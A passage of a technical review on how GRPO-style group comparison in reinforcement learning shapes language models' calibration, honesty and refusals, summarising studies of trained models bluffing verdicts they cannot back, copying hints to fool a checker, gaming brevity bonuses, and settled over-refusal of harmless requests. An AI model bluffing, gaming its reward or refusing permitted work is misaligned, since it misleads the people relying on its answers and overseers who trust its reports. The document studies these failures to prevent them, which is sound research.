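Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event from data that recorded only whether it happened. The reward for predicting a probability p̂ is log p̂ when the event happens and log(1 − p̂) when it does not, so a prediction of 90% receives −0.11 or −2.30, respectively. This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning its average is highest when the prediction equals the true probability, so it would not explain overconfidence in the trained model.

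Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and measured the gap in each bin between the average prediction and how often the event happened. If the predictions in a bin average 80% and the events happen 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2. The ECE is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

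One experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden probability drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The "model" was a table of adjustable numbers used to pick a prediction from 1% to 99% for each category. The other used data from laboratory work in which biologists turned down about 2,000 genes one at a time with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained with groups of four rollouts to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of cell activity.

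| Method | Artificial data: ECE | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy doesn't measure this overconfidence, because it counts only whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%. A model that always predicts 1% or 99%, on the correct side, should have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.24 on such data, which is almost exactly what GRPO produced. Such a model also gives the same prediction for a 55% case as for a 95% case.

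Bereket and Leskovec got nearly the same results on the artificial data with a very tight cap on probability ratios, so the cap was not responsible for the overconfidence. The CRISPR figure for GRPO may overstate what a careful designer would see, because the two researchers evaluated all four methods at the same training step, and GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier.

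### Why the higher prediction wins

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the rollouts in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. All of them are scored against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for predicting 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
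| Advantage of 90%, centering only | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

With centering alone, training correctly discourages the 90% prediction, because its rare losses are much larger than its frequent gains. But dividing by the spread of the rewards, which is 0.13 when the event happens and 0.55 when it doesn't, makes the gain and the loss equally large. Only their frequency then matters, and because the event happens more often than not, training reinforces the prediction. A 99% prediction in its place would also get +0.4. Division removes the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign, as it does for a lone answer among abstentions.

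For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO's average advantage for a prediction is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀,

where p is the true probability, and r, μ and σ are the prediction's reward, the mean reward and the spread. The subscript 1 marks the case where the event happens and 0 the case where it doesn't. If the predictions are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no distortion. Once predictions gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The predictions then rise, and the two spreads move further apart.

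When all the predictions are close to some value m, the ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is (1 − m) to m, and training acts as if the odds of the event were the true odds multiplied by the predicted odds. With a true probability of 70% and predictions near 70%, the odds become 7:3 times 7:3, or 49:9, so training pushes the predictions toward 84%. Once they reach 84%, the same calculation gives a target of 93%, so even a model that starts out perfectly calibrated drifts toward 100%.

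The same ratio holds for any smooth proper scoring rule, so switching the reward to another such rule would not help. This supports a conjecture by Bereket and Leskovec, who found the same pattern of advantages for the Brier score but did not train a model with it. Dividing by the spread of a large batch should avoid most of the problem, because the outcome of one event barely changes that spread, but Bereket and Leskovec did not test this.

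### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They prove that centering still preserves the average update, up to the usual constant factor. Dividing by the spread, in the limit of large groups, changes the probabilities that training aims for. Apart from the small constant in the denominator, the new target for outcome k is proportional to

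qₖ/σₖ,

where qₖ is the probability that the evidence supports and σₖ is the spread of the rewards when outcome k occurs. The result depends on how the spreads line up with the probabilities. In this made-up example, the evidence supports 50%, 30% and 20% for outcomes A, B and C.

| Spread if A, B or C occurs | Target for A, B and C | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 50%, 30%, 20% | None |
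| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 71%, 21%, 7% | Sharper |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 38%, 31%, 31% | Flatter |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 38%, 46%, 15% | B overtakes A |

Dividing by the spread therefore does not necessarily cause overconfidence when there are more than two outcomes. It is certain to sharpen the forecast only if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

Ye and colleagues chose centering without division for their own system. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 16 rollouts per group. To test the choice, they also trained versions with division, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

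| Training reward | Brier score with division | Without division | Unusable forecasts with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Unusable forecasts receive the worst possible score, which explains about half of the gap in the first row but almost none of the gap in the second. When Ye and colleagues compared only events for which both versions gave usable forecasts, the version without the division still gave significantly better probabilities. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they ranked the right outcome first.

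The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the logarithmic reward and division made the forecasts worse. The forecasts in these runs were too sharp, as in the yes-or-no experiments. This result agrees with the theorem, even though the theorem assumes that all rollouts in a group see the same evidence, and agents that run their own searches do not.

This is also the largest model in any controlled test of division described so far, so the effect is not limited to small models. The finished system, which did not use division, reached a Brier score of 0.626, and part of the improvement came from training on several forecast dates per event.

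### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model that answers a question and then states its confidence is also predicting an event, namely that its answer is right. The best-known training method for this is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Its reward is

Y − (Y − c)²,

where Y is again 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer and c is the stated confidence. An answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model reports p honestly. More accurate answers therefore always earn more, and no other confidence earns more for the same answer.

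They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and with a right-or-wrong reward. The first two rows of the table show results on the kind of questions used in training. The last row shows the average over six other question sets for the models trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

| Test | Right-or-wrong reward: accuracy, ECE | RLCR: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
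| Mathematics | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Other question sets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was asked to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Rewarding abstention did not teach finer judgments of confidence either. A model trained that way had an ECE of 0.31 when told to answer every question and report its confidence.

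Damani and colleagues did not divide by the spread, suggesting that omitting this step might help on examples with extreme miscalibration. Their results therefore show that a calibration reward works with centering, but they don't show how division would have changed the outcome. They also show that models can be overconfident without division. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards almost always stated confidences of 90% to 100%, and its ECE on the other question sets was worse than the untrained model's 0.40.

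Division would do more or less harm depending on whether the answers in a group agree. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each obscure question of a certain kind, and 70% of these answers are right. Each group is then entirely right or entirely wrong, so the correctness term cancels and the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence. As in the earlier example, division gives a stated confidence of 90% an average advantage of +0.4 when groups are split between 70% and 90%.

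If the answers to each question vary instead, right and wrong answers are in the same group, and their advantages are divided by the same spread. Suppose 70% of the answers in a very large group are right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones come with a confidence of 90%, and the rest with 70%. The 90% reports then have an average advantage of −0.02 with centering alone and −0.03 after division by the spread, so division doesn't reverse the preference for the 70% reports.

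The comparison can still make models state too much confidence when groups are small. With eight rollouts, all the answers are right about 6% of the time, and dividing by the tiny spread in those groups makes the average update favor stating 90% confidence. With 32 rollouts, the number Damani and colleagues used, such groups almost never occur at this success rate. These are calculations that no experiment here has checked. They suggest that the risk is greatest for errors a model repeats every time, which more sampling would not reveal.

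### Hedging in words

None of these studies changes only the comparison group while training a model to hedge in words. The closest evidence again concerns confidence expressed in numbers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to every sentence. They mainly targeted faithfulness rather than accuracy, meaning that the score should match how consistently the model makes the same claim when sampled again. They left out the division and report that this worked better. This fits the other results, but it does not show whether the version with division was overconfident or wrong in some other way.

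Reinforcement learning does not train the verbal hedges in their system's answers. A separate model adds them afterwards, rewriting each answer to turn the confidence scores into suitable phrases. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues separated the two stages partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases, and measures of faithfulness do not penalize repetition.

Two other studies don't settle how the comparison affects confidence. *EmoCaliber* (2025) trained a model to name the emotion in an image and state its confidence. Its last stage of training left out division by the group's standard deviation, following Bereket and Leskovec, and rewarded the logarithmic score of the stated confidence as well as correctness. Calibration improved during this stage, but the study can't separate the effects of these two choices. *LoVeC* (2025) trained confidence scores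 in long answers with GRPO and with DPO, and found that GRPO ordered the scores more consistently, but the two methods differ in much more than what they compare.

Ordinary training usually has no reward for confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on how sure the model sounds. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a hedge in a right answer gets the same reinforcement as the answer itself.

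The effect on hedging should depend on whether the hedge comes before or after the answer. If the model writes "but I'm not certain" after its answer, those words can no longer affect the reward. The average direct effect of training on them is then zero, for the same reason that baselines drop out, although individual updates still change them at random. If the model expresses doubt before it answers, training discourages the doubt whenever attempts that begin this way succeed less often than the others. A model could therefore lose its early hedges without being rewarded for sounding confident, and dividing by the spread would change only how strongly each prompt contributes to the loss.

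## When does a bluff or a cheat win the comparison?

A bluff or a cheat wins the comparison when it gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt at the same prompt. The reward function determines which one does, and subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the result. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, however, can shift the point at which the two are equally favored, in either direction. Training on other prompts can also make a model bluff where honesty would get a higher reward. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters.

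### A verdict that no test can confirm

Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. In an example from Bottman and Oblomkov, the function finds the nth term of an arithmetic progression. The right version returns a + (n − 1)d, and the faulty one returns a + (n − 2)d. A model that answers "buggy" must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the right version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so a program can confirm the claim. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a function that passes some tests may still fail others.

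An answer of "correct" gets a reward of b without being tested. An answer of "buggy" gets r if its counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. On a faulty function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always gets b. A real checker would run its tests first and reward the bluff only when they missed the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov left the tests out, so every faulty function stands for one whose bug the tests miss.

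Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work on faulty functions. If k of n rollouts bluff and the others attempt a counterexample, the mean reward is on average (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. After centering, the average advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr), attempt: k/n · (pr − b).

If b is larger than pr, bluffs score higher on average than attempts in any mix of the two. Attempts can still score higher in a particular group if their counterexamples happen to work.

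With b = 0.3, r = 0.204 and p = 0.735, an attempt's average reward is 0.15, half that of a bluff. In a group with four of each, a bluff has an advantage of +0.075 and an attempt averages −0.075. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with these rewards, the share of faulty functions it labeled buggy fell from 66% to zero within 20 steps.

The reward caused this collapse. Bluffing maximizes the reward on faulty functions, and any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer would produce the same update on average, up to a constant factor.

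### Seven tests of the break-even point

The formula predicts that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions. They measured p before training and used groups of eight with centering but no division. Two conditions use code, one with a Qwen model and one with a Phi model. Four use Datalog, a simple logic language. In these, the model says whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A proof certifies "derivable", and a full list of everything that does follow certifies "underivable". A program could check both, but the experiment deliberately gives a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer plays the role that "correct" plays for code.

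The seventh condition is the sweep of penalties on school mathematics described earlier. Adding the penalty L to every reward leaves the centered advantages unchanged. After this shift, abstaining always earns b = L and a right answer earns r = L + 1. Here, collapse means the model says "I don't know" to problems it can solve.

The table gives the nearest ratios at which every run collapsed (at most 20% honest verdicts on held-out items) or survived (at least 60%). The "sharpened" models had extra training that rewarded only valid certificates.

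| Task and starting model | p | All collapsed at pr/b = | All survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

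No run above 1 ended in collapse. Four of the six complete ranges contain 1, and the other two lie below it, so some models stayed honest when the formula predicted they would not. Most endpoints of these ranges come from a single run.

### A lottery with the same starting pay

The two ranges below 1 arise because p rises during training. If the checker rewards only valid certificates, the model gets better at producing them. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the result as a race. Bluffs crowd out honest attempts at first, but if p rises enough for pr to exceed b before honest attempts disappear, they become more common again.

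A test of this on Datalog replaced the checker with a random reward. Answering "underivable" received r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the certificate was valid. Honest attempts therefore received the same average reward at the start as they would have with the checker, but improving them did not increase it.

At a ratio of 0.95 with two-level proofs, the share of honest verdicts in all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

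In the runs with the checker at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Validity on the training items rose by 12 points. About 11 of those points came from better certificates, and about 1 came from the model choosing easier items to attempt.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived. Before running three-level proofs at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three runs survived, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

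The comparison group was the same under both rewards, so it can't explain the difference. Rewarding improvement kept the honest runs from losing the comparison.

### What correct programs teach about buggy ones

The break-even formula covers only faulty functions, but the training set also contains correct ones. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training reinforces it. Because the same weights produce the verdict on every function, this also makes the model more likely to call faulty functions correct. In the same way, training on the low-accuracy questions described earlier makes the model more likely to abstain on easy questions.

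Let h be the probability that the model calls a particular function buggy. Its group pushes the log-odds of "buggy" by an average amount proportional to h(1 − h)(pr − b) if the function is faulty, and to −h(1 − h)b if it is correct. The factor h(1 − h) is zero when the model always gives the same verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov add up these pushes and find that a training step makes the model more honest about faulty functions exactly when

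p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b).

W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over the faulty and the correct functions, and they measure how unsettled the model's verdicts on each class still are. The coupling s measures how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a faulty one, relative to an update on another faulty function. On correct functions, c is the extra reward for the right verdict over the wrong one, which is b for code. The success rate p̃ is weighted toward faulty functions on which the model still gives both verdicts.

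Honesty has to earn enough reward to outweigh both the bluff and the pull from the correct functions. For the Qwen coding model, s was 0.89 and the two classes were about equally unsettled, so κ was 0.92. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only when pr/b is above about 2.1, where p is the plain success rate. The formula treats all pairs of functions in a class alike and gives only the direction of a single step.

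As the verdicts on correct functions settle during training, W_o shrinks and κ falls. A run with κ between 1 and about 2.1 should therefore dip toward bluffing and then recover. The table shows the runs with the Qwen coding model, which at the start called 66% of faulty functions buggy and 80% of correct functions correct. Each row is one run of 100 steps, except the last, which is a run of 30 steps.

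| pr/b | Faulty called buggy, step 10 | Faulty called buggy, end | Correct called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, faulty functions only | 92% | 100% | 0% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model almost completely stopped calling faulty functions buggy between steps 20 and 60, then began to recover. Someone who stopped that run at step 40 would have concluded that the reward favored bluffing, though an honest attempt earned 25% more reward than a bluff at the start. The dip was much smaller on Datalog. With two-level proofs and ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

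Training only on faulty functions sets κ to zero. In the one run that did this, the dip disappeared and the model called 92% of faulty functions buggy by step 10. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy too. Training on correct functions had encouraged bluffing, but those functions were also the only examples for which "correct" was the right answer.

This pull comes from shared weights, not from the comparison group. At a ratio of 1.25, comparison within each prompt's group reinforces the right verdict on average, for both faulty and correct functions. Replacing the prompt mean with a batch mean would not change the average pushes, so we expect the dip would remain.

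### Paying too much for honesty

The coupling also works in the other direction. If the honest verdict pays very well on faulty functions, the push toward "buggy" spreads to correct ones, where it is wrong. Let s′ be the coupling in this direction. The correct functions' own groups can no longer hold the model back once

p̃r/b > 1 + (W_o · c)/(s′ · W_t · b).

For both coding models, this ceiling is a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2, based on the measured couplings. With pr/b at 2, the models ended training calling correct functions correct 79% and 78% of the time, close to their starting rates of 80% and 74%. With pr/b at 3, the rates fell as low as 13% and 30% during training and ended at 45% and 52%.

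On code, the ceiling on the reward is barely above the level at which the early dip disappears. Almost any reward large enough to make the model more honest about faulty functions from the start also leads it to report bugs that don't exist. A designer who tracks only the share of bugs found would miss this, since that share was highest in the runs with the largest reward.

The ratio can go higher in Datalog. A valid proof earns 1, more than the 0.6 that Bottman and Oblomkov gave for answering "derivable" without one, so derivable items offset the push more strongly. With two-level proofs, the predicted ceiling was about 4, higher than any ratio they tried.

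### Start generous, then cut

Because of the race and the dip, a designer who wants to end with a low reward for honesty may do better to start with a high one, wait for the model to improve and the other class to settle, and then cut it. By the formula, the cut is safe once pr/b, computed with the model's current success rate and the new reward, exceeds 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. By then the success rate was 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. At every later evaluation, at least 89% of the model's verdicts were honest, and the model avoided the deep dip seen in runs that trained at 0.95 from the start. Some bluffs returned after the cut, reaching about 8% of the answers on underivable items, but most of the groups that contained them favored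 the honest attempts.

The gain was larger with three-level proofs. After training on valid certificates alone, the sharpened model trained with the reward that gave the unsharpened model a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, its share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%, while the unsharpened model's share ended at 20% to 47%.

The rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary. In another run, the generous phase used the lottery, so the success rate did not improve and the ratio after the cut was only 0.93. That model's share of honest verdicts fell to 29% but recovered to 83%. The evidence for the schedule comes from one generously trained model per proof depth, and nobody has tested it on code.

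### The collapsed model can still tell the cases apart

A model that calls everything derivable might have lost the ability to tell what is derivable from what isn't. To check, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the starting model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on two-level Datalog.

Given one random derivable item and one random underivable item, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. The activations therefore still contained the information needed for an honest verdict, which supports calling these answers bluffs rather than mistakes. But training had shifted the scores, so with its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of underivable items as derivable. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, it classified at least 91% of items correctly with the same cutoff.

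### Two equal rewards, one easier to earn

Designers often add a second reward to correctness, such as a bonus for short answers. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show why the easier of two equal rewards tends to win. In their model, one approach aims for correctness and succeeds with probability ρ. A shortcut earns the bonus every time. With probability η, either approach earns both rewards at once. The shortcut's lead in average reward is then

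(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

times the value of earning one reward instead of none. It is positive unless ρ or η equals 1. When no answer can earn both rewards, this is the code example with r = b, where an attempt loses to the bluff whenever p is below 1.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the shortcut from any starting point, even if the model initially prefers the correct approach. The proof also covers Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient. The exact gradient uses the true average rewards and has no comparison group, so the failure comes from how the designer combined the rewards.

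MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them, is a partial exception. With groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, a model that starts out favoring the correct approach can keep favoring it if η is above 0.18. Below that value, the shortcut wins with MO-GRPO too.

They then trained models on hard mathematics problems with two kinds of bonus, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A problem counts as "solved" if at least one of four attempts was right.

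| Reward and method | Brevity bonus: solved, average length | Negative-answer bonus: solved, share negative |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 tokens | 48.1%, 4% |
| Equal rewards, GRPO | 13.8%, 9 tokens | 2.6%, 99.9% |
| Equal rewards, Dr. GRPO | 17.4%, 29 tokens | 3.6%, 100% |
| Equal rewards, MO-GRPO | 15.1%, 9 tokens | 3.3%, 99.9% |
| Bonus only if correct, GRPO | 45.3%, 220 tokens | 49.4%, 3% |

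With the brevity bonus, the model learned to write a bare guess. All three ways of computing the advantage failed similarly, as we would expect if the reward caused the failure. The last row shows a run with a different reward but the same GRPO comparison. A correct answer earns half a point, a correct answer that also qualifies for the bonus earns one point, and everything else earns nothing. This change mostly preserved correctness and still shortened the answers by a third.

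### What division adds

Dividing by the spread matters when the two rewards differ. In an appendix, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate its effect for the two-level Datalog model. The break-even point moves from pr = b to r = b, or from a ratio of about 1 to 0.77. Division would therefore favor honesty at reward values where the undivided reward favors bluffing.

This happens because dividing by the spread gives more influence to groups in which every attempt succeeds. Suppose b = 0.6, r = 0.65 and p = 0.77, and four of eight rollouts bluff. An attempt's average reward is 0.50, which is less than the 0.6 for a bluff. If all four attempts succeed, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.65. Centering gives each attempt an advantage of only +0.025, but dividing by the small spread raises it to +1. When an attempt fails, the spread is much larger, so division enlarges the advantages far less. Averaged over all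 outcomes, the four attempts have a total advantage of −0.20 with centering alone and about +0.44 with division.

If r is slightly below b, each successful attempt in the same groups receives −1, so the break-even point is near r = b. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train with division, so this prediction is untested.

When success is rare, dividing by the standard deviation can favor the bluff instead, for the same reason that it can erase the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3 and the reward for success, r, is ten times the reward for a bluff, b, so that an attempt earns three times as much as a bluff on average. In a group with one attempt and seven bluffs, the attempt's average advantage is (2 × 0.3 − 1)√7, or about −1.06, while centering alone would make it positive.

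Li and colleagues find both effects when they give the bonus a smaller weight than correctness. The table shows the largest bonus, as a fraction of the correctness reward, at which the correct approach still wins. The figures are for groups of eight when no answer can earn both rewards.

| Success rate ρ | Centering only | GRPO, starting mostly with the correct approach | GRPO, starting mostly with the shortcut |
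|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

With centering alone, the limit is the success rate, as the average rewards imply. Division raises the limit when the model usually succeeds and can lower it when success is less common. In the bottom right cell, the shortcut won even with the smallest bonus tested, a thousandth of the reward for correctness. When no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are zero and the bonus, so division cancels the bonus's size.

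The comparison causes this harm, because the reward would otherwise favor correctness. The training runs are consistent with this account but don't rule out other explanations. With GRPO and weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the negative-answer bonus, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still gave negative answers 99.9% of the time, while a 4-billion-parameter model did not collapse. Li and colleagues did not repeat these runs without division. Before training, the smaller model had solved only 14% of the problems in four attempts, so on many of them even a bonus of this size may have given a higher average reward than trying to be correct.

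### When the checker pays equally for cheats and right answers

A cheat can also spread when it earns the same reward as a right answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace six digits with pairs of digits by a given rule. The checker looked only at the last two of the twelve output digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward.

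Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The table shows averages over five runs on test prompts.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Cheats among accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

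Correct answers and cheats gain equally when compared with rejected answers, but cheats appear more often at the start of training, so training reinforces cheats more often.

The simplest version of this has one right answer, one cheat and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. If their probabilities are π_G, π_H and π_N, the exact gradient changes the log-odds of cheating rather than answering correctly at a rate of

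π_N(π_H − π_G).

Whichever of the two accepted answers is more common becomes more common still. No comparison group appears in this calculation.

In a language model, answers also share weights. Let g_G, g_H and g_N be the average gradients that make right answers, cheats and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of cheats among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues prove that, under the exact gradient, this share grows exactly when

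(g_H − g_G) · (g_G − g_N) + q‖g_H − g_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also favors cheats over right answers. The second term reflects how common cheats already are. With three separate scores, the condition reduces to q being above one half, but shared weights can lower that threshold. In a toy problem with shared features, correctness rose and then fell when cheats started at 30% of accepted answers, but it kept rising for the whole recorded period when they started at 10%.

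The language model experiment always used division. But division scales the advantages of a cheat and a right answer in the same group by the same factor, so it can favor one over the other only by changing how much each prompt counts.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a method that uses only the prompts, answers and checker scores can't guarantee fewer cheats without risking fewer right answers. This record would look the same if the right answers and the cheats among the accepted answers were swapped. Every comparison group uses the same record, so choosing a different one can't provide that guarantee either.

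Outside information did help. In further runs from the same starting model, Moya and colleagues gave each accepted answer a one-in-four chance of getting a label that showed whether it was truly correct. They used these labels, about 72 per run, to steer the updates away from cheats. Correctness rose to 95.2%, and cheats fell to 4.4% of all answers.

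## Can the comparison group strengthen or wear away refusals?

When every sampled response to a prompt is a refusal, the comparison group determines whether refusing gets any reinforcement. It should have little effect on the average refusal rate, which should depend much more on the reward and on training on other prompts. No published experiment appears to change only the comparison group and measure refusals, so this conclusion rests on derivation and indirect evidence.

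### Eight refusals

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the model refuses all of them. Refusing earns a reward of 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, and a helpful answer earns the opposite. The mean reward for the batch is then 0.5.

| Eight refusals of | Reward | Advantage against prompt mean | Advantage against batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
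| A harmful request | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A harmless request | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Comparing answers to the same prompt treats right and wrong refusals alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* about groups whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. When they trained models with GRPO on harmful prompts, about half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers.

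The batch mean penalizes wrong refusals, but the penalty has little effect when the model almost always refuses. If the model refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, a refusal with an advantage of −0.5 lowers the log-odds of refusing by only 0.5 × 0.01, so a group of eight refusals lowers them by 0.04. Most of the probability these refusals lose goes to other wordings of the same refusal. A group with one helpful answer lowers the log-odds by 0.53, but only about one group in 13 contains a helpful answer.

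Averaged over all groups, the log-odds of refusing fall by 0.079 per group with the batch mean and by 0.069 with the prompt mean. The second decrease is the usual 7/8 of the first. Both are small for the same reason that a model that rarely abstains has trouble learning to abstain.

A designer therefore can't correct settled over-refusal just by switching to a batch mean. The model first has to give some helpful answers, and comparing responses to the same prompt can then reinforce them.

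### What still acts on a unanimous group

A penalty for over-refusal doesn't help if every rollout receives it. One version of the reward in *InvThink* (2025), a method for safety training, subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a prompt that a judge considers safe. If all eight rollouts refuse, the group mean also falls by 0.3 and the penalty cancels. If one rollout helps, the other seven refuse, and all eight are equally safe, the size of the penalty makes no difference because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The same happens with a lone answer among abstentions.

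The KL penalty still acts on such a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on 190 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. On a harmless request, the penalty would likewise pull the model toward its original behavior, which doesn't help if the original model already refused.

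Some training programs also use an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that when every answer the model can reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, this bonus spreads probability more evenly over the unsafe answers. In their experiments, unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied but remained common. By the same argument, if a model consistently refuses a prompt, the bonus would vary the wording of its refusals without making it more helpful.

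Supervised examples can supply the missing behavior. *CHASE* (2026) uses them for the opposite problem, a model that keeps complying with disguised harmful requests. After GRPO, it collects the model's best refusals and trains the model to imitate them. If the model never refused a particular prompt, another model writes the refusal. This second stage also needs helpful answers to harmless prompts, to keep the trained model from refusing too much.

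### Rewarding confidence relative to the group

In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) strengthened refusals without telling the model which requests were harmful. They sampled four answers per prompt and rewarded answers with low average entropy, meaning the model had little uncertainty, on average, about the next token. GRPO then compared the four answers with one another.

Refusals tend to score above average because earlier safety training taught the models to repeat a few stock phrases. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe refusals averaged an entropy of 0.48 and harmful answers averaged 1.16. In a group of two typical refusals and two typical harmful answers, the refusals would get centered advantages of +0.34 and the harmful answers −0.34, or +1 and −1 after division by the spread.

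When every response in a group is a refusal, this reward usually still produces a training signal, because the refusals differ slightly in entropy. If two refusals have an entropy of 0.45 and two have 0.50, the more predictable pair gets an advantage of +1 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore continues to make refusals more predictable after the model has stopped complying.

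The table shows results for all four models. Shen and colleagues tested them on harmful requests disguised with 20 attack methods, and on competition mathematics and programming.
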